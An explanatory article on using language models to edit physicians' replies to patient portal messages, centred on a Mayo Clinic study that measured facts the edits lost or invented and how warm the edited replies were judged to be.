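# Language models as editors of physician-written replies to patients

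## Three ways to use a language model in answering patients

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Hospitals and researchers have tried using these models to answer the written questions that patients send to their doctors. The model can answer the patient itself, draft a reply for a clinician to correct, or edit a reply that the clinician has already written. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that a model is safer as an editor than as an author, because the physician then supplies the medical content and the model changes only the wording. Their proposal grew out of work at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group.

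### Patient portals and the message load

Patients send these questions through a patient portal, a secure website or app for exchanging written messages with clinicians. The portal is part of the electronic health record (EHR), the patient's digital chart of results, medicines and notes, so a patient can read a test result and ask about it in the same place. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal. Richwine (2025) analysed a national survey for the US government in *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* and found that 65% of people had opened their portal or online record in the past year, up from 25% in 2014.

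The number of messages has grown even faster. Jane Long of New York University and colleagues studied the records of 140 million patients in a database run by Epic, a large supplier of EHR software. They found that the average patient wrote 0.99 portal messages a year in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). Those messages came on top of other care. Over the same years, office visits rose from 2.37 to 2.77 per patient, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, while telephone calls fell by only 6%. Messaging has also grown in Croatia, where the median family medicine practice handled 42 email consultations in 2019 and 3,669 in 2025, according to *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices*.

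US physicians spend about 0.8 hours on the inbox for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, and much of their work in the electronic health record falls outside clinic hours. Payment has not kept up with this work. The US agency that runs Medicare created billing codes for portal messages, but a message qualifies only if it involves a medical decision and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*). *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders* reports that few clinicians use the codes. Long and colleagues warn, as reported by AJMC (2026), that without paid time for the inbox, clinicians will keep doing the work unpaid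 in the evening or patients will get no answer.

Hospitals turned to language models mainly to lighten this load. A workflow in which the clinician still writes every reply is at a disadvantage for that purpose, so it needs a justification other than saved typing.

### One question, three workflows

Luo and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a man who has had his prostate removed and wants to know when he can ride his bicycle again. A good answer depends on when he had the operation, how he is healing and whether anything went wrong. They had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash sort 163 portal messages from patients who had had the same operation, and it classed 149 as impossible to answer without the patient's own record.

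In write-then-edit, the clinician writes the reply and the language model edits it. Suppose the surgeon looks at the chart and types "No cycling until the six-week visit." The model receives the patient's question and that line, with an instruction to make the wording kinder without changing the medical advice. It might return a version that acknowledges how much the man misses riding and then gives the same advice. The surgeon reads the new version and sends it.

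In draft-then-review, the language model drafts the reply and the clinician corrects and sends it. The model works from the patient's message and, in some systems, parts of the record. The surgeon then sees the message with a draft beneath it and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank page, as Hu and colleagues describe. A draft could give the man a waiting time that suits most patients but is wrong for him because his wound is healing slowly, and the surgeon would have to notice the error. Most hospital pilots of this kind have used GPT-4 inside Epic's inbox, as Guo and colleagues report, and the time savings have been inconsistent.

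With an autonomous reply, the language model answers the patient without a clinician reading the answer first. The man gets his answer in seconds, but if it contains an error, only he is in a position to catch it, and he asked because he did not know the answer.

| Workflow | Who supplies the facts | Who decides on the advice | Who checks before the patient reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-then-edit | The clinician | The clinician, before the model runs | The clinician, against their own text |
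| Draft-then-review | The model, with the clinician's corrections | The clinician, after seeing the model's draft | The clinician, against the chart and their own knowledge |
| Autonomous reply | The model | The model | Nobody |

The comparison involves two hazards, hallucination and automation bias. A hallucination is a statement by a model that its source text or the facts do not support. For an editing model, the source text is the clinician's reply. If the model told the cyclist to buy padded shorts, that would be a hallucination because the surgeon never gave that advice, even though it is harmless and perhaps sensible. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A surgeon with thirty messages left at nine in the evening could easily do this with a fluent draft that seems about right.

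### The forum study of 2023

Much of the interest in kinder wording goes back to one early experiment. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions that physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a public Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer strangers. In December 2022 the researchers pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and saved the answer. Three health professionals from a team of five then read each question with both answers, unlabeled and in random order. They chose the better answer and rated both for quality and empathy on five-point scales.

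The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians'. The ratio was larger for empathy, at nearly ten to one. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

One published example shows what the raters were responding to. A person had splashed bleach in one eye and was afraid of going blind. In three short sentences, the physician said the eye sounded as if it would be fine, advised flushing it and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that needed urgent care and ended with reassurance. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, although it did not include the Poison Control number.

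Length accounts for part of the result. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When they looked only at physician answers of more than median length, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter to 62.0%. Other limits are harder to adjust for. The five raters were all co-authors, and no patients rated the answers. The raters did not separately check the answers for accuracy or invented information. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers without access to their charts, unlike a surgeon answering a patient they recently operated on. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, add that the much-quoted ratios compare raters' scores and do not measure clinical effectiveness or patient satisfaction.

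Later work has supported the finding on tone, but its results on quality are mixed. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated ChatGPT's answers higher for both tone and quality. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* tested ChatGPT on harder questions about drug treatment, most of them from physicians. ChatGPT's answers contained factually wrong information three to eight times as often as those written by physicians. Both experiments used models much older than those of late 2026, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The contrast between easy lay questions and hard specialist ones is more likely to have lasted.

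Ayers and colleagues suggested that the chatbot draft replies for physicians or support staff to edit. Hospitals began trying this arrangement, called draft-then-review, within months. The study's results fit the reverse arrangement equally well. If physicians' answers are medically adequate but curt, the doctor could write the answer and a model could make it warmer.

### "Augmented intelligence" and the medical bodies

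The idea that a doctor should stay in charge of AI is older than ChatGPT. In June 2018 the American Medical Association (AMA) passed its first policy on AI, which it called "augmented intelligence". Jesse Ehrenfeld, a board member, said then that AI combined with a human clinician could outperform either alone. That is a prediction about performance, and it may be false for a given task. The term now expresses something closer to a principle. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* currently defines it as AI in an assistive role, designed to enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. More than 80% of US physicians now report using AI in their work, twice the share in 2023.

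AMA policy has also become more specific. The current text, reprinted in the AMA Private Practice Physicians Section's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), bars AI tools from producing or augmenting communications on a physician's behalf "without that physician’s consent and final review". This rules out autonomous replies sent in a doctor's name. It treats the other two workflows alike, since a physician reads the text before it is sent in both.

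Two further clauses slightly support having the physician write first. One defines the "qualified human" who must oversee clinical decisions as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without the AI. A physician who writes each reply demonstrates that ability every time. Under the other, physicians should apply their own judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm rises. That clause is about the whole course of treatment, though, so applying it to the order of steps in answering a message is an interpretation.

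At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted new policies that again describe AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In a proposed resolution, the private-practice section goes further and asks for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The resolution cites a pilot in Utah in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions independently. Full autonomy is therefore no longer hypothetical in American medicine, though renewing a prescription is a narrower job than answering a worried patient.

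In October 2025, the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, replaced its statement on augmented intelligence, WMA (2019), with WMA (2025). The new statement sets out a "physician-in-the-loop" rule, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect clinical care. The WMA also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, provided that humans remain accountable. It warns that clinicians may rely too heavily on opaque systems, and that delegating tasks must not erode the skills they need when the system fails.

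These positions settle who is responsible, but not whether that person will catch a mistake. Haimovich and Fazel consider human oversight necessary, but they write that "supervision alone does not establish safety".

### What the safety argument claims

The usual argument for write-then-edit is that the reply is safe because the doctor wrote it. This argument combines three claims about safety, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others, with a separate expectation about benefit.

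The grounding claim is that a model invents fewer facts when it is given the clinician's text. For this to hold, the model has to improve a reply without adding medical content, dropping any, or changing how certain the reply sounds. This is difficult when the reply is short. If the surgeon writes one line and the model is told to sound warmer, it has to add sentences that express sympathy without giving new advice. It is easy for an editor to invent less than a model that answers the cyclist without access to his chart. But a drafting model with the relevant notes also has a source text, so the grounding claim is only interesting if the editor invents less than that model too. Even a perfectly faithful editor repeats the clinician's own errors in friendlier language.

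According to the judgement claim, a clinician who writes first decides independently of the model. This is true only if the surgeon reaches a decision before seeing any text from a model, which fails if the inbox has already displayed a suggested answer or an AI summary of the chart. The surgeon must also stick to that decision when the edited version comes back subtly different. Even then, independence may not make the advice better, because a model's draft can contain useful reminders as well as misleading advice. A doctor answering the bleach question, for example, might have been glad of a prompt about how long to rinse. Writing first protects patients only if clinicians lose more by following bad drafts than they gain from good ones. It could even make replies worse if doctors write less carefully because they know a model will edit them.

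Clinicians may find errors more easily in an edit of their own text than in a model's draft, because they remember what they wrote and can compare the two versions. With a draft, they have to search for errors, which *Human vs. artificial intelligence* suggests may sometimes take longer than writing the answer. But clinicians who have just written a reply may assume that the edited version still means the same thing and skim it, and if the model rewrites every sentence, the two versions are hard to compare line by line. Researchers could test this fairly by planting the same errors in edits and drafts and counting how many errors clinicians catch in each.

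Supporters also expect kinder and clearer wording, which is the reason to use a model. Patients' judgment matters most here, and the forum study did not ask them. They would have to find the edited reply warmer, understand it at least as well, and still notice the surgeon's one line of advice among four lines of sympathy. The improvement would also have to be worth the clinician's time, because write-then-edit requires the clinician to write the reply and then read the edited version, while in the other two workflows the clinician might not have to write it at all.

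## The Mayo Clinic editor and its fact check

The Mayo Clinic study, which Luo and colleagues published in January 2026, bears mainly on the grounding claim. The researchers had language models make physicians' existing replies kinder, then counted the medical facts the edits dropped and those they added without any basis in the original. The study does not test the judgement claim or the checking claim, because it used old messages and no physician had to approve an edit during a working day.

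### The messages and the models

The 163 exchanges involved men with prostate cancer who had their operations between December 2018 and October 2023. The researchers sampled at random from messages in the category "Patient advice request" and kept only the first question and answer of each conversation. The questions averaged 82 words, and the physicians' replies averaged 66 words in about five sentences. The standard deviation for the replies was 50 words, so some were only a line or two.

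Four models edited the replies: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three models with downloadable weights (Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B). The size of the Llama model is unclear, because the methods section gives 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a supplementary table gives 70 billion. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones were available by December 2026. The sample of messages is also narrow, and an editor that handles questions about recovery from one operation well might do worse with a change of insulin dose.

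### Two editing prompts

The researchers began with a very short prompt, the written input that a model receives. This simple prompt contains the patient's question, the physician's reply, and an instruction to make the reply more empathetic while preserving its meaning and writing style. It does not define empathy or specify what counts as a change of meaning.

Two urologists then read all 163 replies that Llama 3.1 had edited with this prompt. They objected to 32, about one in five, because the edit contained made-up information or a clinical error. Luo and colleagues responded with a refined prompt, which adds ten rules to the simple one. They do not say which error each rule addresses, but for most rules it is obvious from the wording.

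| Rule in the refined prompt | Error in Llama 3.1's edits that it answers | Replies with that error |
|---|---|---|
| Add no follow-up or next step | Follow-up the physician had not recommended | 13 |
| Make no clinical assumptions or diagnoses | Assumption or speculation | 7 |
| Introduce or infer no medical facts | Clinical inaccuracy | 4 |
| Add no advice, warnings or treatment instructions | Unnecessary advice | 4 |
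| Add no false reassurance or overconfidence | False reassurance | 2 |
| Add no unnecessary doubt, fear or alarming language | Unnecessary doubt or fear | 2 |
| Show empathy through tone, not medical content | Added medical content in general | – |
| Keep roughly the original length | No matching category | – |
| Keep the physician's tone and sentence structure where possible | No matching category | – |
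| Revise only what is necessary | No matching category | – |

The most common error was adding unnecessary advice, which is easy to mistake for kindness. An invitation to book another appointment, for example, can worry a patient who is healing normally and fill the clinic with visits that no doctor asked for. Another edit added more mundane advice, that a bicycle seat with more cushioning could help.

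The model is asked to make replies warmer, but it can't make a one-line reply like the surgeon's much less curt without breaking the rule about length.

A more serious gap is that none of the ten rules requires the model to keep every instruction the physician gave, though six forbid it to add something. The heading above the first two rules calls for factual accuracy, but an accurate reply can still lack a warning. The urologists' categories don't cover omissions either, although the automatic check found many. A model that follows the length rule while adding sympathy might even cut advice to make room.

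The researchers also wrote the rules after seeing what went wrong in these 163 exchanges, then tested the refined prompt on exchanges from the same set, so the rules may work less well on messages from another clinic. The researchers mention a further prompt that asked for only essential changes, but it is not in the appendix, and the main comparisons cover only the simple and refined prompts.

### Soft and hard constraints

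Even a well-written prompt makes unwanted text less likely, not impossible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability given the prompt and the text so far. When it edits a reply, it writes the whole reply again from the first word, so even a sentence that comes back unchanged could have come out differently. The rule against new advice makes the model less likely to write "padded shorts" after "When you ride again", but nothing in the software blocks those words.

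Language models have also made unnecessary changes in other editing experiments. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked models to make only grammar edits to essays by human writers, but the models still changed the meaning significantly. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports similar behavior in five frontier models that repaired computer code. Given a program that was already nearly correct, the models often rebuilt parts of it or added defensive checks, as though asked to make it as robust as possible. They did this less when explicitly told to preserve the original code. Llama 3.1's extra follow-up appointments seem to be the same kind of mistake, so there is some reason to expect the refined prompt to help.

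The errors can also build up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models repeatedly change a document and then reverse the change, and measured how much of the original survived. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. After the first two edits, the loss was only 3% to 6%. That figure is more relevant to a portal reply that a model edits once, but the comparison is still loose because the documents ran to thousands of words and the tasks were harder, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files. Giving four of the models basic file-editing tools did not help, and they mostly used the tools to rewrite whole files.

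*Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes an older kind of text-editing model, LaserTagger, which labels each word of the source text "keep" or "delete" and can insert a phrase before it. The phrase must come from a fixed list of 500, which the researchers compiled from the most common insertions in the training data. A simple program then assembles the new text from the labels. If the list contained "I'm sorry, but", such a system could put it in front of the surgeon's ban on cycling and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. It could not recommend padded shorts unless that phrase was on the list. The list is a hard constraint, and a hospital could read all 500 phrases before using the system.

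Hard constraints do not guarantee the right meaning, because deleting a word can reverse a sentence. Malmi and colleagues list an error that changed a postal service from "in no way responsible" to "responsible". Both LaserTagger and a model that wrote every word from scratch were prone to this kind of error. If an editor deleted "No" from the surgeon's line, the patient would read that cycling was allowed, even though the editor had invented nothing.

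The fixed list also limits what the editor can write. With 500 phrases, LaserTagger could reproduce 85% of the training examples that merged two sentences into one, but only 40% of the grammar corrections and 31% of the examples that split one sentence into two. According to *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (Malmi, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the approach suits tasks in which the old and new texts largely overlap. It is poorly suited to adding sympathy, because a sentence that recognises how much a particular man misses riding has no counterpart in the surgeon's reply. Phrases from a short approved list would also soon sound canned.

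Designers can loosen the restrictions, but they lose some control. The system in *Felix* (2020) can also reorder the words it keeps, and some other editors choose their insertions from a full vocabulary, which makes invented advice possible again. A model that can delete words will not necessarily notice a wrong one. In *Reviser* (2026), self-correcting models deleted a planted, plausible wrong word with a probability of 0.05, barely more than the 0.04 for a correct word. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) likewise reports that its model tended to leave errors alone when the surrounding text still read smoothly, as it can when a doctor's reply gives the wrong number of weeks.

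A hospital could combine the two approaches by letting a modern model write only an opening and a closing sentence while ordinary software pastes the physician's text between them unchanged. The new sentences could still contradict the physician's instructions, and the advice would stay as blunt as before. Luo and colleagues did not test this design. Their editor rewrites the whole reply, so they needed a way to find out what had changed.

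### How the fact check works

Luo and colleagues adapted their check, the MedFactChecking Score, from *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to split 2,168 clinical notes into single facts and test each fact against its note. They apply the same idea to the physician's reply and the edited version. Gemini 2.5 Flash does all the checking.

The fact check begins by listing the medical facts in each reply. The prompt specifies the smallest independent statements, so "Start antibiotics twice daily for 7 days" becomes three facts: start antibiotics, take them twice daily, and continue for seven days. The prompt excludes expressions of support, small talk and repetitions of the patient's symptoms. Otherwise, a sentence such as "I'm sorry the incision is still sore" would count as an invention whenever the physician had not mentioned the soreness. However,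 the exclusion means the check might miss an edit that misstates a symptom.

The model then tests whether the text entails each fact, meaning that if the text is true, the fact must be true too. Munnangi and colleagues illustrate this with a report that fluid around the left lung has increased since an earlier scan. The report entails that there is fluid on the left side, but not that a CT scan showed the increase, because it doesn't specify the type of scan. Gemini returns 1 if the text fully supports the fact and 0 if any part lacks support, so a direct contradiction and a harmless addition both get 0.

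Testing in both directions gives two measures:

Fact recall = facts in the original reply that the edited reply entails ÷ all facts in the original reply

Fact precision = facts in the edited reply that the original reply entails ÷ all facts in the edited reply

Low recall means the edit lost information, and low precision means it added some. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

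Suppose the surgeon had written a slightly longer reply to the cyclist: "No cycling until the six-week visit. Walking is fine. Call us if you see any blood in your urine." An editor returns this: "I know how much you miss riding. Please hold off on cycling until your six-week visit. Walking is fine, and it will speed up your healing. Call us if you see a lot of blood in your urine. When you do ride again, padded shorts will help."

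| Fact in the original reply | Does the edited reply entail it? |
|---|---|
| No cycling until the visit | Yes |
| The visit is at six weeks | Yes |
| Walking is fine | Yes |
| Call if there is any blood in the urine | No |

| Fact in the edited reply | Does the original reply entail it? |
|---|---|
| No cycling until the visit | Yes |
| The visit is at six weeks | Yes |
| Walking is fine | Yes |
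| Walking speeds up healing | No |
| Call if there is a lot of blood in the urine | Yes |
| Padded shorts will help | No |

The edit preserves three of the four original facts, so recall is 0.75. The original supports four of the six edited facts, so precision is 0.67, and F1 is 0.71.

The line about blood shows why the check needs both directions. A man who should call about any blood should also call about a lot of it, so the weaker warning passes the precision test. Only the recall test can catch that the edit dropped the instruction to call about a small amount. Even then, the checking model has to detect the change from "any" to "a lot", and such models can miss changes that small. The score also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. The weakened warning could delay treatment, but it counts as one error, the same as the harmless one about the shorts.

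Luo and colleagues average the scores in two ways. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the replies' scores, so every reply counts equally. Micro-averaging pools the facts from all the replies before calculating a score, so replies with more facts count for more. If a second reply contained one fact and the edit kept it, macro recall for the pair would be (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.88, while micro recall would be four facts out of five, or 0.80.

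Replies without medical facts need a special rule. If neither version contains a fact, the score is 1, and if only one does, it is 0. An edit that adds a tip to "Glad to hear it!" therefore scores 0 for recall, even though the original had no facts to lose. The rule affects only the macro figures, since a reply without facts adds nothing to the pooled count.

### How far to trust the fact check

The researchers tested the check on Llama 3.1's edits with the simple prompt. The physicians' 163 replies contained 934 facts, and Gemini flagged 191 of them as lost. Two machine-learning scientists reviewed each flag and confirmed 139 (72.7%). Of the 1,230 facts in the edited replies, Gemini flagged 262 as added, and the scientists confirmed 219 (83.6%). Many of the false alarms came from rewording that kept the meaning. On this evidence, the check somewhat overcounts both lost and added facts.

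Gemini's fact check may also miss lost or invented facts. The validation did not measure how many, because the scientists reviewed only the facts that Gemini had flagged. They did not check the 743 original facts it had passed as preserved or the 968 edited facts it had passed as supported. If Gemini had wrongly accepted one in twenty of those 968, the edits would contain about 48 invented facts beyond the 219 confirmed ones.

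Earlier work gives some reason to worry that the fact check may accept unsupported statements. Munnangi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of whether a text supported a statement with those of clinical experts, using 1,036 pairs of texts and statements. GPT-4o accepted 96.1% of the statements that the experts considered supported, but it rejected only 64.7% of those they considered unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer and may do better, but the Mayo study does not measure this.

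Munnangi and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash close behind GPT-4o on their own clinical data, and chose GPT-4o as their judge because it had the best F1 score on four of five test sets. Luo and colleagues misreport this result, saying they chose Gemini because the earlier work had found it the most accurate model for this job. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the four editors. If it tends to treat a certain rewording as harmless when it edits, it may make the same mistake when it checks, which would make its results look better relative to the other models'.

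The model can also make mistakes when it extracts facts. If it leaves a warning off its list of original facts, the edit can drop that warning without lowering recall. Experts reviewed 20 lists of facts for Munnangi and colleagues and found only one complete. The models also differed in how finely they divided the text. For hospital discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. Portal replies should be easier to split because they are much shorter than most of those notes. Using Gemini for every reply at least keeps the counting method consistent.

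The urologists' review is a better guide to whether the check finds errors that matter, because they read the edits without seeing the check's output. The check had flagged at least one fact of the same kind in 29 of the 32 replies they objected to (90.6%). The three it missed were a follow-up recommendation, a clinical inaccuracy and a case of false reassurance. The test was fairly lenient, since any flagged fact of the right kind counted as a match and Gemini had raised 453 flags across the 163 replies. That many flags is acceptable for comparing models, but a surgeon who saw nearly three warnings per message, most of them trivial, would probably stop reading them.

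### Ranking empathy

Luo and colleagues measured empathy with 3EM-Ranker, which gives a language model the patient's question and two replies and asks which reply is more empathetic, or whether they are equally so. They used Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 as judges and compared the physicians' replies, the edited versions and replies that the models had written from the question alone.

Letting the judge call a tie was new. In the Mayo group's earlier paper, *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024), the judge had to choose a winner every time, even when the two replies were equally warm. That forces arbitrary choices, which would be a particular problem when comparing two edits of the same reply, since they often differ only slightly.

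For a human comparison, three men who had had the same operation read pairs of replies, one from a physician and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and chose between the same three options. Their "alignment score" with the judges was 0.57 for Qwen3 and 0.55 for Llama. Luo and colleagues compare these scores with 0.23 for the older method and conclude that the new one matches human judgement much better.

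That conclusion depends on what an alignment score is, which the paper does not define. The 0.23 was a Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If the new scores are also correlations, the improvement is real and the agreement is moderate. If they are the share of pairs on which the judge and the patients agreed, comparing them with the 0.23 would mean very little, because the two measure different things.

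Three patients are also a weak standard for something as personal as empathy. In *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions*, three patients rated 70 pairs of replies, and their Fleiss' kappa was −0.15. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, so they agreed slightly less often than if they had chosen at random. The clinical experts who judged entailment in *FactEHR* reached 0.67. With so little agreement among the patients, their majority vote is poor evidence of what most patients would feel, and a judge that matched it perfectly might still not predict that well.

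The judges' prompt does not define empathy, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Shetty et al. (2026) used more explicit criteria to study portal messages. They first identified places where a patient had given the clinician an opening for empathy, for example by describing a health problem or a barrier to care, and then coded whether the clinician's answer expressed any. Only 64 of 483 answers (13.2%) did. With criteria like these, a judge could at least explain its choice. Without them, a model might choose replies for their length or stock phrases of concern, much as the human raters in the forum study may have done. The three patients also never chose between two edited versions, so their choices can't be used to check the judges' ranking of the simple prompt against the refined one.

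### The privacy argument

Luo and colleagues also argue that a model that writes replies needs patients' data, and that earlier studies had to remove identifying details by hand, which takes a lot of work. They present editing as a way to reduce both this problem and factual errors.

Their prompts do not support this. Both versions of the editor receive the patient's full question and the physician's reply, which may add a test result or a date. Editing therefore exposes slightly more information than the kind of generation they compare it with, in which the model receives only the question.

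The argument is stronger when the editor is compared with a drafting system that reads the patient's record. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes six models that drafted replies from the patient's messages and medical history. An editor can do without the history because the physician has already read it and chosen what matters. This comparison is also more realistic, since the Mayo study estimated that about nine in ten of its questions needed the record. It supports a narrower claim, that editing needs less of the chart than drafting does.

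To protect patients, two medical students and a urology resident still removed names, dates, phone numbers and addresses from every message by hand, a laborious step that editing was supposed to make less necessary. Mayo also ran all the models on its own platform, under the safeguards that US health-privacy law requires. For the 2024 paper, the group had removed identifying details in the same way and then sent the patients' messages to OpenAI's GPT-4 over the internet. Running the models in-house avoids that transfer, whether they edit replies or draft them.

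Munnangi and colleagues warn that patients may still be identifiable in their de-identified notes. Even with the name removed, a portal question can carry the same risk if it mentions an unusual complication, a job and a cycling club.

A hospital could protect patients' privacy better by leaving the patient's question out of the prompt. The model would then receive only "No cycling until the six-week visit." It could soften the wording, but its sympathy would be generic because the prompt would not mention that the man missed riding. The researchers included the question to give the model enough context, and they did not test how warm the edited replies would be without it.

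## What the Mayo Clinic experiment found

All four models made the physicians' replies sound warmer, according to the language models that judged them, and all four changed the medical content. The size of the change varied widely by model.

### Facts lost and added

The table shows the results for the simple prompt, which is only an instruction to make a reply more empathetic without changing its meaning. The physicians' 163 replies contained 934 medical facts, or 5.7 per reply.

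| Editor | Original facts lost | Facts in the edited replies | Unsupported facts among them | Unsupported facts per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 (8.5%) | 1,194 | 113 (9.5%) | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 191 (20.4%) | 1,230 | 260 (21.1%) | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 202 (21.6%) | 1,373 | 320 (23.3%) | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 190 (20.3%) | 1,429 | 355 (24.8%) | 2.2 |

Gemini did much better than the others, but a surgeon who used it for thirty messages in an evening would still have to find about 21 additions and 15 omissions. Qwen3 would make about 65 additions in the same thirty messages.

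The percentages for unsupported facts also make the models look somewhat better than they should. Gemini's edits contained 1,081 supported facts, more than the 934 in the originals, even though Gemini had dropped 79 of those. The edits must have stated some of the physicians' facts twice, or in a form that the fact check split into smaller pieces. Repeating a true fact raises precision without making the reply safer. Relative to the number of facts the physicians wrote, the unsupported additions came to 12% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen3.

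Luo and colleagues conclude that size made little difference among the three models with downloadable weights. Their data may not support this, because it is unclear which Llama they used. If it was the 8-billion-parameter model, the three ranged only from 7 to 14 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size.

Counting only the losses and additions that the two machine-learning scientists confirmed gives a rough correction for false alarms. By that count, Llama lost about 15% of the original facts, and about 18% of the facts in its edits were unsupported. Both figures would be higher if the check missed any errors.

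The urologists objected to only 32 of Llama's 163 edits, although Llama had added some 260 unsupported facts, so they either considered most of the additions harmless or overlooked them. They did not review Gemini's edits. If the same proportion of Gemini's additions were objectionable, they would have objected to about 14 of its 163 edits. This is a rough guess, because a better model might also make milder mistakes.

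### Gemini as its own judge

Because Gemini 2.5 Flash also checked the facts in its own edits, its lead could be partly an illusion.

Other models favour their own work on similar tasks. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether an answer met a requirement that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. When an answer failed the requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to say it met the requirement if they had written it. The bias varied a lot between models and tasks. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 favoured its own answers, while Llama 4 Maverick judged its own more harshly than others'. Pombal and colleagues did not test Gemini. They found less bias on questions of accuracy than on communication, which is mildly reassuring for a fact check.

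A model can also prefer its own work because that work is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early research on self-preference for failing to separate this from bias. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right every time. Gemini was probably the strongest of the four editors, so we should expect it to have some lead.

A pessimistic calculation shows how much the bias could matter. In the earlier FactEHR work, GPT-4o failed to reject about 35% of unsupported statements. If Gemini missed the same share in other models' edits and 53%, about one and a half times as many, in its own, then, ignoring false alarms, it would have made about 240 unsupported additions instead of 113, and Llama about 400 instead of 260. Gemini would still have made fewer than Llama, but a fifth of the facts in its edits would be unsupported. The ranking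 of the models is therefore more reliable than the 9.5% rate of unsupported facts reported for Gemini.

### Why short replies attract additions

The models added proportionally the most facts to the shortest replies. For replies under 200 characters, or roughly 35 words, Gemini's edits contained 1.45 times as many facts as the originals, and Qwen3's contained 1.9 times as many. For replies over 600 characters, the edits contained about as many facts as the originals. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones, while Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length.

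Luo and colleagues suggest that the models treat a brief reply as incomplete and fill in what seems to be missing. The prompt encourages this. It contains the patient's whole question, which might describe his soreness, his sleep and how much he misses cycling, followed by the physician's reply, "No cycling until the six-week visit." Developers train chat models to answer questions fully, and this reply leaves most of the question unanswered.

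Part of the pattern, however, comes from how precision is calculated. Adding one unsupported fact to a reply with two facts gives a precision of 0.67, while adding one to a reply with ten facts gives 0.91. An editor that made one addition to every message would therefore seem to do worse on short ones. But the proportion still matters to the patient, because a third of the medical advice in the shorter message would come from the model.

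This is a problem for write-then-edit, since curt one-line replies most need an editor. A hospital could refuse to edit replies below a certain length, but it would lose much of the benefit. It could also ask physicians to write more, which would take more of their time.

### More empathy, more invention

The researchers also had Gemini edit the replies with the simple prompt three times, asking for an "empathic", a "high empathic" and an "extreme empathic" version. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then to 0.78, so the share of unsupported facts rose from about one in eleven to more than one in five. The average edited reply contained 1.45 times as many facts as the original in the "empathic" version and 2.41 times as many in the "extreme empathic" version.

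The fact check ignores sympathetic phrases such as "I understand", so the fall doesn't come from counting them as invention. But many ordinary kind remarks make medical claims. "Soreness at this stage is completely normal" is comforting, but it is also a clinical judgement about a man the model knows almost nothing about. "You'll be back on your bike before you know it" is a prognosis. A model that has run out of sympathetic phrases and still has to sound warmer will tend to reassure, explain and offer help, and each of these can introduce a new fact.

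The first increase, from "empathic" to "high empathic", accounted for 11 of the 13 percentage points lost. A hospital manager who strengthened the instruction slightly after patients complained about cold replies could therefore double the rate of invented facts without noticing.

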